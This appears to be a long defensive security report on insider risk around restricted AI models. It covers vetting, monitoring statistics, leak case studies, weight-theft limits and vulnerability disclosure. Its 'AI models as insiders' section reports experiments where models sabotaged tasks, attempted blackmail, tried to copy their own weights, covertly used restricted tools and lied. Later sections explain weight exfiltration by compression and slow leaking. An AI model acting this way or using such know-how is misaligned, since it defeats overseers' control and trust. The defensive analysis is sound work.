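Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, quotes David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, who thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview. Lindner said a leak was "bound to happen" and that companies need to further limit access to their most vital systems. Small defenders often depend on outside specialists, so a company that bans all contractors to reduce the number of people with access may leave flaws unrepaired. An employee who needs a specialist's help might also lend the specialist a login, which would be worse than providing a controlled account.

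Suppose the supplier needs an expert in payment terminals for 30 days a year, and its own engineers cost $100 an hour. The table uses invented prices to compare three ways to get the work done.

| Option | Cost for the year | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ban contractors and hire a full-time expert | $180,000 | The employee could misuse the access, or the company may find nobody to hire |
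| Supervised access for a contractor | $51,000: $45,000 in fees, $3,000 for supervision and $3,000 for set-up | The contractor could misuse the model between checks |
| Results-only service from an approved firm | $64,000: $60,000 in fees and $4,000 to confirm the findings | The firm holds the supplier's code and a list of its flaws |

Hiring becomes cheaper than supervised access if the supplier needs the expert for more than about 110 days a year. For 30 days, supervision and set-up add only $6,000 to the contractor's fees. An engineer supervises by spending an hour a day comparing the contractor's requests with the assigned task. For a model that writes exploits, the engineer could instead operate the model while the contractor advises. This would take the engineer's whole day and bring the total to about $72,000, which is more than the results-only service costs.

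The results-only service avoids creating another account, but the firm's analysts know less about the product and cannot easily ask its engineers about suspicious code, so they may miss flaws or report false ones. The supplier chooses supervised access because its engineers can judge the contractor's requests. A water utility with no security staff could not properly supervise a contractor and would be better off buying the results-only service.

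## Preventing and detecting misuse by insiders

Hardware keys and short-lived tokens do little to stop misuse by people who are supposed to have access. OpenAI leaves GPT-Rosalind customers to choose their own insider controls. The right controls depend on why people might misuse their access, and some who misuse it mean no harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) quotes US government guidance that insiders can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

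| Kind of insider | What could happen at the supplier | Controls that help most |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | An engineer sells the list of unrepaired flaws | Narrow access, separation of duties, logs that the person cannot control |
| Coerced | A criminal threatens an engineer and demands the list | A confidential way to get help, and limits on what one person can do alone |
| Careless | An engineer sends a flaw report to a personal email account | Software that blocks the mistake, and reporting without punishment |
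| Fraudulently hired | An impostor gets a remote job under a stolen identity | Meeting the person, and handing over the laptop face to face |

A careless insider can later be coerced. For example, an engineer who hides a careless mistake for fear of losing her job gives a blackmailer something to use against her, so the supplier should not punish people who promptly report honest mistakes.

### The executive who oversaw the inquiry into his own theft

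Peter Williams worked for Trenchant, a company that makes *zero-day exploits*, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker. Trenchant sells them only to the US government and its allies. From April 2022, Williams stole at least eight components and sold them to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, his contracts with the broker were worth up to $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million.

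Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), which draws on the court record, reports that Williams copied the tools onto a portable hard drive and then to his own computer. Isolating the network made it harder for outsiders to break in, but did not stop an authorised person from taking a copy.

Williams could also see all activity and logs on the network. He became general manager in October 2024, the month Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had one of its tools, and he oversaw the person who investigated the leak. Trenchant later dismissed one of Williams's subordinates, who heard from colleagues that the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. The subordinate denied this, saying he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to Chrome ones, according to Zero Day's *The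 Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Williams sold another tool in June 2025, days before he met the FBI about its own investigation.

The clearest failure was the lack of separation of duties, because the same man could take the tools, read the logs and supervise the inquiry. The supplier already has an auditor who can read logs but cannot use the model. It should add a rule that nobody investigates the loss of something they could have taken themselves. Under this rule, if the full flaw list leaked, the finance director would hire an outside investigator because the head of product security would be a possible suspect.

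The supplier should also block portable drives on machines that hold the list. Engineers who need to move test files can sign out one of two encrypted drives, which takes a few minutes each time.

A check at hiring would probably have found nothing. Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency and had been with Trenchant or one of its predecessors for about six years before the first sale.

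### Workers hired under false identities

North Korean IT workers have obtained remote jobs by posing as Americans. In one scheme, which ran from about 2021 to October 2024, the organisers used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 US companies. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* puts the companies' legal fees, repairs and other losses at at least $3 million. Helpers in the United States ran *laptop farms*, keeping hundreds of the companies' laptops in their homes so that the workers appeared to be in the country.

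One victim was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. California Insider reports that, according to the indictment, an impostor got a full-time remote job there as a software engineer in January 2024. The company sent the work laptop to one of the helpers, who passed it to another, who installed two remote-control programs on it. Over the next few months, someone overseas used the laptop to access files that included export-controlled military data.

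The contractor's identity check failed because the person who did the work was not the real owner of the identity. The contractor also failed to control the laptop, since a stranger could receive it and install software on it. Paperwork would not necessarily have exposed the fraud. In a separate case, Fortune (2025) reports that a helper named Chapman filled in identity forms for the workers and looked after their laptops.

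The hardware keys the supplier gives its named users would not solve this problem, because a helper at the laptop farm can touch the key when asked. The supplier therefore meets each user in person before granting access to the restricted model. A manager compares the user's face with a government identity document, confirms that this is the person the company interviewed, and hands over the laptop and keys. If ten people join the group each year and half live far away, five trips at $800 each cost $4,000 a year.

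The supplier also blocks remote-control programs, but some laptop farms used hardware that relays the keyboard and screen without a program on the laptop. Someone could also pass the meeting and then give the laptop to a helper. Bringing remote staff to the office a few times a year to explain their recent work to colleagues would make this deception harder to keep up.

The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* reports that eight laptop farmers were sentenced for such schemes in five months. That figure does not show what share of remote applicants are impostors, which most companies would have no way to measure.

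### The Brute Ratel leak

Brute Ratel is a program that security testers use to imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. Its developer, Chetan Nayak, sells it only to customers who pass his checks, much as providers vet customers for restricted models. NetSec.News reports that buyers needed a business email address, that Nayak looked at their work history, and that a licence cost $2,500 a year.

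In 2022, researchers found attackers using the program. Nayak said that a disgruntled employee of one of his customers had leaked the licence, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Several security publications repeat this, but they rely on what he told one news site, BleepingComputer. He also had a reason to prefer this explanation to a failure of his own checks. The program's attack files do identify the licence holder, so he could tell which customer the licence belonged to, but the files would not show who had leaked it.

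If Nayak is right, the customer failed to stop one of its own staff from passing the licence on, and his checks on the buyer were not at fault. Other attackers did get past those checks by setting up fake US companies, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Brute Ratel*.

Nayak revoked the leaked licence, but could not revoke a *cracked* copy of the program that spread later, because it worked without a valid licence. In September 2022, someone uploaded a complete copy of the program to VirusTotal, a site where people scan suspicious files, and the cracked copy then spread on criminal forums. Security Affairs' *A cracked copy of Brute Ratel post-exploitation tool leaked on hacking forums* reports that Nayak blamed a Russian-speaking group called Molecules, so this leak was apparently separate from the employee's. A provider would also be unable to revoke model weights that someone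 had copied.

Criminals adopted Brute Ratel less widely than many people expected. *The Phantom Menace* (Gallagher, 2023) found fewer than 20 separate detections, excluding tests, among customers of the security company Sophos between September 2022 and March 2023, compared with thousands for a rival tool, Cobalt Strike. One reason is that criminals could already get stolen copies of Cobalt Strike free. Another is that the leak of Brute Ratel let security companies study it and improve their defences. The second reason may not apply to a restricted model, because a model can write a different attack each time, which gives defenders less fixed code to recognise.

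### Vetting in proportion to access

Commercial background checks usually cover only criminal records and past employment. Gekker and colleagues contrast them with government security clearances, which also examine a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental-health treatment and social media. They propose adapting parts of the clearance process for AI developers. A software supplier lacks the legal powers to carry out most of these checks, and would have no good reason to run them on all 600 staff.

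The supplier uses three levels:

- Everyone gets the ordinary checks on identity, right to work and references.
- The 40 named users also have the face-to-face identity check. The supplier telephones their previous employers on numbers it finds for itself, and checks criminal records where the law allows.
- The access administrators, the auditor and anyone who can export the full flaw list declare second jobs and other conflicts of interest. The supplier repeats their checks every three years and whenever their duties change.

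The extra checks on 43 people cost about $6,450, assuming $150 a person. Gekker and colleagues warn that stricter vetting can also slow research, put off good recruits and leave a company dependent on too few people. For example, if only one engineer is cleared to open the flaw list, urgent repairs stop when he goes on holiday.

Vetting also has limits. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) states that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate insider risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. It cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it had not achieved the security needed to defend against sophisticated insiders. The supplier should therefore spend more effort on limiting what each person can do than on judging their character.

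#### How the United States vets people who handle pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with dangerous germs and toxins, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax. Nobody may handle these materials without an FBI security risk assessment. The applicant supplies a form, a photograph and, for a first assessment, fingerprints. The FBI then checks for anything that legally disqualifies the person, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful drug use. For the most dangerous materials, known as Tier 1, the laboratory must also assess whether the person is suitable, both before granting access and while access continues.

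The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* lists 8,902 active assessments in 2024 and 18 people who were denied access. The law excludes whole categories of people, most of whom would never misuse a pathogen, so the programme did not necessarily stop 18 attackers. The low number does not prove that the check is pointless, since people who expect to fail may not apply. Laboratories also reported nine losses that year. Eight were record-keeping errors, and in the other case the laboratory recovered its material.

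The programme adds paperwork and can also hinder research. The presidential order that created Tier 1 (reproduced by CustomsMobile) warned that problems in laboratory oversight could discourage legitimate work. It told agencies to reserve the strongest protection for the most dangerous materials and to consider removing some of the others from the list.

Official reviewers have questioned how well vetting and inspection work. In 2009, the US government's biosecurity advisory board found little evidence that assessments of personal reliability could predict who would become a threat, and advised against a national assessment scheme. In 2017, Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens, was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversaw and might not be inspecting the riskiest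 work closely enough.

The supplier can copy the idea of a short list of clear disqualifying facts, which is quick to check and applies equally to everyone. It should not expect the list to identify someone like Williams.

### Strain, threats and departure

Williams told the court he had suffered from anxiety, depression and burnout, and his brother described financial pressure. His wife wrote that he had ignored her suggestions to step back from his responsibilities. Prosecutors replied that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025, and that he wanted a more luxurious life. Both sides were arguing about his sentence, so neither account is reliable evidence of why he stole.

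Support for staff under strain is worth having even if it would not have stopped him. The supplier lets any named user give up access for a few months without giving a reason or losing pay. There are 40 users, so colleagues can usually cover the work. The offer would fail if managers treated a request as a confession, so requests go to the personnel department, and the user's manager learns only that the access has ended.

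A coerced employee needs to be able to ask for help without being treated as a suspect. Suppose a criminal learns that the billing engineer has large debts and offers to clear them in return for the flaw list. If she reports this, the supplier moves her to other work, helps her contact the police and keeps her job open. If the supplier dismissed people in her position, the criminal could threaten to tell her employer. Dual authorisation also protects her, because she can truthfully tell the criminal that she cannot get the list alone.

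Delaney and colleagues recommend that AI developers tell regulators whether they have confidential reporting channels for staff who think someone is targeting them. The supplier's channel should also accept reports about colleagues, and its reports should go to someone outside the security team, such as an external lawyer. Otherwise, an employee who suspected the head of product security would have to report that suspicion to him.

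The Brute Ratel story, if true, illustrates the risk from people who have fallen out with their employer. When a named user resigns, the supplier immediately removes their access to the full flaw list and to any model that writes exploits. It also checks what they have exported in the past 30 days. Someone leaving on good terms can keep ordinary access to their assigned product until their last day. If six named users leave each year, each with a month's notice, removing all access on resignation would lose six person-months of work with the model. When the supplier dismisses someone, it removes all their access before the meeting where it tells them.

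### Why most alarms are false

Behavioural monitoring software raises an alarm when someone's activity looks unusual compared with their own past activity or their colleagues'. Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms, because malicious insiders are rare.

Suppose that one person in 10,000 becomes a malicious insider each year. Nobody knows the true rate, so this is only an assumption. Suppose also that the software detects 95% of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people each year. For the supplier's 600 staff:

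1. The expected number of malicious insiders is 600 ÷ 10,000 = 0.06 a year, or one about every 17 years.
2. The software detects 95% of them, which gives 0.057 true alarms a year.
3. It also flags 1% of the other 599.94 people, which gives about 6 false alarms a year.
4. The share of alarms that are real is 0.057 ÷ (0.057 + 6) = 0.94%, or about one in 106.

The answer depends heavily on what the 1% refers to. Some software assesses each person every month. If it wrongly flags 1% of innocent people each time, it raises 72 false alarms a year.

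| What the supplier monitors | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 staff, 1% wrongly flagged each year | 6 | 1 in 106 |
| All 600 staff, 1% wrongly flagged each month | 72 | About 1 in 1,260 |
| The 40 named users, 1% wrongly flagged each year | 0.4 | 1 in 106 |
| The same 40, if malicious insiders are ten times as common among them | 0.4 | About 1 in 12 |
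| All 600 staff, 1% wrongly flagged each year, with a second check on every alarm | 0.3 | About 1 in 7 |

Monitoring only the 40 named users reduces the number of investigations to two every five years. Monitoring fewer people does not by itself make an alarm more likely to be real, but criminals would probably concentrate on recruiting people with valuable access, and that would make it more likely.

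The last row assumes a second check that confirms 90% of real cases and clears 95% of false ones. The supplier would then detect about 86% of malicious insiders instead of 95%. The two checks must also be independent. An engineer working through the night on an urgent repair may trigger one alarm for unusual hours and another for opening many files, both for the same innocent reason.

The supplier should therefore respond to an alarm by checking work records, never by making an accusation. The auditor first checks whether an assigned task explains the activity, which might take half an hour. If no task explains it, the auditor and someone from the personnel department decide together whether to speak to the person. The supplier does not dismiss anyone because of an alarm alone. The treatment of Williams's subordinate suggests how much a mistaken suspicion can harm both the person blamed and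 the search for the real thief.

#### What tests of monitoring show

Researchers have few real cases to work with, so they often test detection software on simulated companies. One version of a widely used dataset from Carnegie Mellon University has 1,000 invented employees, 70 of whom are malicious. If the software in the example performed equally well on this data, it would raise about 67 true alarms and 9 false ones, so 88% of its alarms would be real, compared with under 1% at the supplier. A good result on simulated data shows that the software can recognise the kinds of theft the simulation's designers thought of, but not that a company that buys it will suffer fewer thefts.

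The US National Research Council examined a similar problem with lie-detector tests in 2003. It imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies, and a test more accurate than it thought realistic. If the test was set to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail. Raising the threshold for failing would reduce that number to about 40, but the test would then miss eight of the ten spies.

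The supplier can measure its software's detection rate by staging harmless thefts. Suppose the auditor asks a trusted engineer to copy dummy flaw reports in 20 different ways, and the software detects 19. The measured rate is 95%, but with only 20 attempts the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. A staged test covers only the methods the engineer thinks of, so the engineer should include the portable drive that Williams used.

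Simple rules may be more useful than software that looks for unusual behaviour. Few people need to export the whole flaw list, so an alert on every such export would produce few false alarms. The auditor can check each export against an approved request.

### Privacy, nationality and trust

Staff may reasonably object that monitoring invades their privacy and treats them all as suspects. In the European Union, an employer needs a lawful basis for monitoring and must keep it proportionate to its purpose. Employees' consent is rarely enough, because they cannot freely refuse. In the United States, an employer that orders a background report from an outside company normally needs the person's written permission, and must give them a copy before using the report to reject them. Disability law also restricts questions about health, so the supplier should not copy the parts of a government clearance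 that cover mental-health treatment.

The supplier can get most of the benefit from monitoring the model's workspace, the flaw list and the machines that hold them, so it does not need to read private messages, record keystrokes or follow people's social media. It tells staff what it records and why, deletes routine records after a fixed period, and requires two people to agree before anyone opens a named person's history. It can keep the exact alarm thresholds secret. Delaney and colleagues advise sharing details of insider defences with regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could use those details as a guide.

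Because of these limits, the supplier would miss an engineer who arranged a sale entirely on a personal phone, though it might still notice the engineer copying the list.

US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin and restricts discrimination by citizenship, with exceptions where another law or a government contract requires it. Employers may not demand extra right-to-work documents from people because they seem foreign. A licence rule like the US directive of June 2026 could oblige the supplier to remove a foreign engineer's access to one model, but would not in itself justify refusing to hire foreign engineers. Because the rules vary by country, the supplier should have an employment lawyer review its procedure before using it.

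Nationality would also have been a poor guide in the cases above. Williams came from a close US ally and had worked for its intelligence service. The North Korean workers appeared from their documents to be Americans, and the people who looked after their laptops were Americans. A rule against foreigners would not have kept out any of the impostors. The face-to-face identity check would have been more likely to catch them, and it applies equally to everyone.

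### AI models as insiders

Pistillo and colleagues propose that organisations treat AI models as possible insiders. They define insider risk as authorised access combined with actions that cause damage, intended or not. Both elements can apply to a model. The US military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users, and some models now run on classified networks. A *misaligned* model, whose goals differ from what its developers or users intended, could misuse such access.

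The concern comes mainly from experiments in which models have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail, tried to copy their own weights, covertly used restricted tools and lied about what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that does these things in an artificial test will not necessarily do them in real use. Models can also leak information by mistake, as a careless employee can.

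Most existing insider-risk programmes cover only people, so an AI agent may have an engineer's access with nobody responsible for monitoring it. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing a model in the setting where it will be used, monitoring it continuously, and keeping controls that limit the harm if testing and monitoring miss something. The supplier's billing agent already has much of this last protection, because its permissions are narrow and humans approve its actions. The supplier can add a rule that a new version of the model gets the old version's permissions only after passing the same tests, which might take an engineer a day for each release.

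The proposal goes too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Several controls used on people have no equivalent for a model. It has no debts to examine or previous employer to call, and there is no reason to assume that the prospect of prison or dismissal would deter it. Copies of one model are also likely to share faults. If one copy writes a harmful change to the billing product and another reviews it, the second may approve it for the same reason that the first wrote it, so the supplier cannot count them as two independent people.

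In other respects, a model is easier to supervise than an employee. The supplier can test it 1,000 times with the same opportunity for misuse, record everything it does without invading anyone's privacy, and stop it immediately without an employment dispute.

The supplier can also make the billing agent's monitor much more sensitive than a monitor for staff, because a false alarm about an agent delays a repair, while one about a colleague can damage a career. False alarms about the agent still take up engineers' time. The agent takes 300 actions a day, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions would stop it three times a day, and an engineer who spends ten minutes on each false alarm would lose half an hour.

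## Protecting model weights and dangerous outputs

The files that matter most are a sensitive model's weights and its dangerous outputs. An organisation can shut down a misused account or AI agent, but it can't recall these files once someone has copied them.

### Why copied weights are worse than a stolen account

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the provider's servers, unlike someone who steals one of the supplier's logins. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can remove the safeguards and run copies unmonitored, and the developer can never withdraw the model. The same is true of stolen weights, although the thief may keep them secret or sell them rather than publish them.

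The safeguards are easy to remove because a model learns during training to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can train it further to comply. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. The provider also filters requests and answers separately from the model, but these filters run on its own servers and don't come with the weights.

### Which user organisations have weights

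Some organisations hold a model's weights because the provider has installed it *on-premises*, meaning on the customer's own machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network. Google offers its Gemini models for customers' data centres, and LaPan (2026) announced in *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* that the computing company Cirrascale would also supply them this way. These are general models, but a provider could deliver a restricted one the same way.

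A customer that hosts a model on its own premises can't necessarily read the model's weights. Gekker and colleagues explain that confidential computing lets a provider run a closed model on hardware it doesn't own and still control the weights. Google's product supports confidential computing on both processors and AI chips, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Other organisations make their own sensitive weights by adapting a public model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find software flaws. Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If a company downloads GLM-5.3 and trains it on its own collection of exploits, the resulting model may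 be more dangerous than the original, and only the company has it.

The sensitive part of an adapted model can be small. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, the developer keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small file of changes, called an *adapter*. If the 25-person biology laboratory adapted a public model this way, a thief could download the original and would need to steal only the adapter, which might be 200 megabytes. The laboratory should guard that file as closely as a complete model.

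### Fewer copies, and keys kept elsewhere

The laboratory first finds out how many copies of the weights it has. Training software saves intermediate versions, backup systems copy those, and a researcher may have put one on a workstation. If the laboratory finds 14 copies, it keeps one in use and one as a backup, and deletes the other 12. The main drawback is that anyone who later wants an intermediate version will have to repeat some of the training.

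The organisation then encrypts the two remaining copies of the weights and keeps the key in a separate service, run by someone who doesn't administer the model's server. A thief who takes a drive or a backup can't read it without the key. But the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server could still copy them from its memory.

### How confidential computing works

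Confidential computing addresses that weakness by protecting the weights while the model is running:

1. The processor sets aside an isolated area, called an *enclave*, and encrypts its memory so that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read it.
2. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a key stored in the hardware.
3. The separate key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
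4. If they match, the service sends the decryption key to the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model and encrypts each answer before sending it out.

If an intruder changes the software so that it saves the weights to a disk, the fingerprint changes and the key service does not send the key. Engineers call the second and third steps *remote attestation*. This checks a machine and is unrelated to the written attestations that customers give to providers.

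The fingerprint identifies the running program but does not show that it is safe. If the approved software has a flaw, an intruder may be able to exploit it from inside the enclave. Confidential computing also does not stop an authorised researcher from asking the model for something dangerous.

Physical attacks are a further gap because, as the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* points out, makers of commercial AI chips exclude them from the threats they defend against. This matters most for on-premises models, because the customer's own staff can open the machine. Data also has to be unencrypted inside the chip during computation. Dell, which sells servers for Google's on-premises product, says that models and data stay encrypted from system memory to the AI chip's memory, but that claim doesn't cover the computation itself. The standard adds that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor's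 enclave for some of their protection, so a flaw in the enclave could also expose the AI chip.

Gekker and colleagues acknowledge a substantial gap between demonstrations of confidential computing and working systems. Organisations have trouble managing the keys, monitoring a system they can't see into and investigating incidents inside it. The effort is easiest to justify when the server is in somebody else's data centre. Confidential computing adds less protection if the same two engineers run the server, approve its software and control the key service, because either of them could approve a program that copies the weights.

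### Isolated machines and limits on outgoing data

The laboratory puts the model's server on a separate network with no internet connection and allows only approved programs to run there. Researchers send questions and receive answers over a single link. An intruder who reaches the server must send the weights out over that link, so the link's speed determines how long the theft takes.

A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits. Dividing this by the permitted outgoing rate gives the transfer time:

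| Permitted outgoing rate | One terabyte | The same file compressed to a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 5.8 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 58 days |

The last column uses a result from Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They compressed a small model of 1.5 billion parameters to a sixteenth of its size. After some retraining, its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. Companies that compress models for everyday use need them to run immediately, but a thief can repair the file first. Brown and colleagues think larger models might shrink 100-fold or more, which would reduce the 93 days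 to 22 hours. They infer this from how closely compressed weights match the originals, and haven't shown that a large model still works well after such compression.

#### Why slow copying weakens the limit

Limiting how fast data can leave a system doesn't stop an attacker from stealing all the model weights, because they can send out a little each day, hidden among ordinary model outputs. The limit therefore helps mainly by giving the defender time to notice.

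Suppose the laboratory has a 2% chance of detecting the theft on any given day. At 1 megabit a second, the thief needs 93 days to copy the full terabyte and has a 15% chance (0.98⁹³) of finishing undetected. If the thief compresses the file first, the copying takes 5.8 days and the chance rises to 89%. The daily chance of detection won't be this constant in practice, but the calculation shows why a transfer-speed limit gives little protection without monitoring.

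#### Setting a limit for the laboratory

The laboratory can set a much lower limit based on how much text its researchers need. If each of the 25 reads ten pages of answers a day, their combined text comes to about 750 kilobytes. An allowance of 100 megabytes a day is over 100 times that, but an intruder would still need 27 years to copy out a terabyte. The laboratory can enforce the allowance in hardware with a serial cable running at 9,600 bits a second, which can't carry more than about 104 megabytes a day, whatever software the intruder controls.

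But the laboratory's model is much smaller than a terabyte. Its 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 14 gigabytes. At the capped rate, an attacker could extract them in 140 days, or in about nine days if they were compressed to a sixteenth of that size. The 200-megabyte adapter would take two days. The SL5 Standard says that such a cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary.

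Reducing the allowance to 5 megabytes a day would still leave more than six times what the answers need, and sending out the adapter would take 40 days. Compression can also help the defender. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, reduced answers to about 3% of their original size by having a model rewrite them more concisely and then compressing the text. With answers that small, the laboratory could lower the allowance again, though its researchers would have to accept abridged answers. Large datasets would go out on an encrypted drive, with two people's approval.

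Brown and colleagues also tested a hidden mark in the weights that identifies the source of a stolen copy. They found that it requires few resources and is reasonably robust. The mark can't prevent theft, but if the working copy and the backup carry different marks, the laboratory can tell which one leaked.

### Administrators, buildings and old drives

An administrator who can change the server's software, raise the data limit and fetch the decryption key can steal the weights without help. The laboratory therefore gives these powers to different people and requires two people to authorise any copying of the weights. If it has only two administrators, it can ask its parent university's IT department to run the key service. Each role needs a deputy, or the model may stay offline while somebody is ill.

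The theft at Trenchant showed that network controls don't stop a person from walking out with a drive. RAND's baseline controls for on-premises AI systems include badge and biometric entry, guards, cameras, and entry records kept for 90 days. A laboratory of this size probably can't afford guards, but it can lock the server in a cage, disable its USB ports and point a camera at the door.

RAND also recommends tracking retired hardware until its destruction, because old drives may still contain weights. When the laboratory stops using the model, it destroys the decryption key, then the drives. A second person checks the serial numbers against the inventory and confirms that nobody can restore the model from a backup. If every copy was encrypted and the laboratory destroys all copies of the key, even a forgotten backup becomes unreadable. No check can rule out a secret unencrypted copy, which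 is another reason to restrict copying from the start.

### What protection against the strongest attackers demands

The SL5 Standard is a preliminary draft from March 2026. It is meant to enable leading AI developers to withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations by 2028 or 2029. The table compares its main requirements with what the laboratory could do.

| Demand | Could the laboratory meet it? |
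|---|---|
| No connection between the protected network and any outside network | Yes, but nobody could use the model from home |
| Only tested and signed programs on machines that can read the weights, with no interactive coding there | Partly, though experiments would take longer |
| A hardware cap on outgoing data | Yes, but the cap is weak for a small model |
| At least two cleared people present in protected areas at all times | Probably not with 25 staff |
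| Windowless, radio-shielded rooms built to US intelligence standards, with a response to alarms within 5 or 15 minutes | No |
| Vetting that approximates a government clearance | No |
| AI chips that resist physical tampering and protect their memory without relying on the host computer | No, because chipmakers would have to build them |
| Physical inspection of critical hardware, using techniques such as X-rays | No |

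The rooms would be a particular burden because any computer with network access to the protected information must be inside one. The laboratory's researchers would have to do all their work with the model in these rooms, without phones or other wireless devices.

Even the leading developers may be unable to meet every requirement. The standard leaves open whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against attacks by a state. It also says that new hardware security features take years to develop.

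The laboratory can still adopt the cheaper measures, which would obstruct a criminal gang. But it shouldn't describe the result as partial SL5, because a state agency would look for any remaining gap, such as an unvetted employee or an unshielded room.

### Unrepaired flaws are weapons too

Limits on the amount of outgoing data can't protect outputs, because a description of a serious software flaw may fit on one page. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2026, and attackers could exploit each one until users install a fix.

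Details of software flaws that have been reported but not yet repaired would be very useful to a thief. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to repair, and that some volunteer maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to maintainers from its separate scans of open-source software, and knew of repairs to 629 of them (12%). The true share is probably higher, since maintainers sometimes repair flaws without announcing it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and these may include mistakes.

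### A procedure for the supplier's findings

#### Storing

The supplier treats a finding as sensitive from the moment the model produces it. A second engineer then tries to reproduce it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a similar review before the company reports a flaw that an automated system found. In Anthropic's scans, outside security firms rejected about 6% of the findings they checked, so the second engineer's check also removes some findings from the list.

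Details of vulnerabilities go into one encrypted store, divided by product. The bug tracker and chat messages contain only a reference number and a neutral title, such as "B-117, input handling". Working exploits go in a separate store on the test network, because they would save an attacker the most work.

The provider may also have a copy. Under *zero data retention*, a provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and outputs, but Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days for its restricted models. The supplier can't delete that copy early, but it can limit the sensitive information in it by leaving its own customers' names and server addresses out of prompts about a flaw.

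#### Sharing

Engineers see the details of only the flaws they are repairing. Customers receive the repair and enough information to judge how urgent it is. If the flaw is in someone else's software, the supplier reports it privately. OpenAI prefers to use a vendor's security email address or GitHub's private reporting, avoids public bug trackers by default, and restricts access to the mailing list it uses for these reports.

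The supplier must also check what its provider allows it to share. Anthropic originally expected Glasswing partners to keep findings largely within the programme. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that partners may now inform other companies, regulators, maintainers and the press, provided they follow responsible-disclosure norms. This lets more defenders act on a finding, but each additional recipient could also leak it.

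#### Disclosing

Researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker a deadline, after which they publish. The usual period has been 90 days, but it is getting shorter. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets these targets for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027:

- 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, and 45 days for others
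- 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw
- an approach to an outside coordinator if the maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days
- a 30-day wait after a repair is available before publishing full technical details

*Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google's flaw-finding team will move to a 60-day disclosure deadline in February 2027 and a 30-day deadline in January 2028.

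Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It reports that these rediscoveries have increased but gives no rate. If each flaw had a 10% chance of rediscovery each month, somebody else would find 27% of flaws within a 90-day window and 10% within a 30-day window.

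A short deadline also puts pressure on overworked volunteers, and exposes their users if the volunteers miss it. OpenAI does not commit to a fixed timetable and usually publishes only with the maker's consent. This puts less pressure on maintainers, but makes it easier for a maker to delay the repair. The supplier uses Anthropic's deadlines for other companies' software, and extends them if the maker is making progress.

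The supplier also has to consider how quickly customers update its own products. If 60% of its 900 customers install a repair within 30 days, 360 are still exposed if it publishes the technical details at that point. It should contact those customers before publishing, and delay publication if many can't update in time. It can't delay for long, because attackers may work out the flaw by comparing the repaired program with the old one.

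#### Deleting

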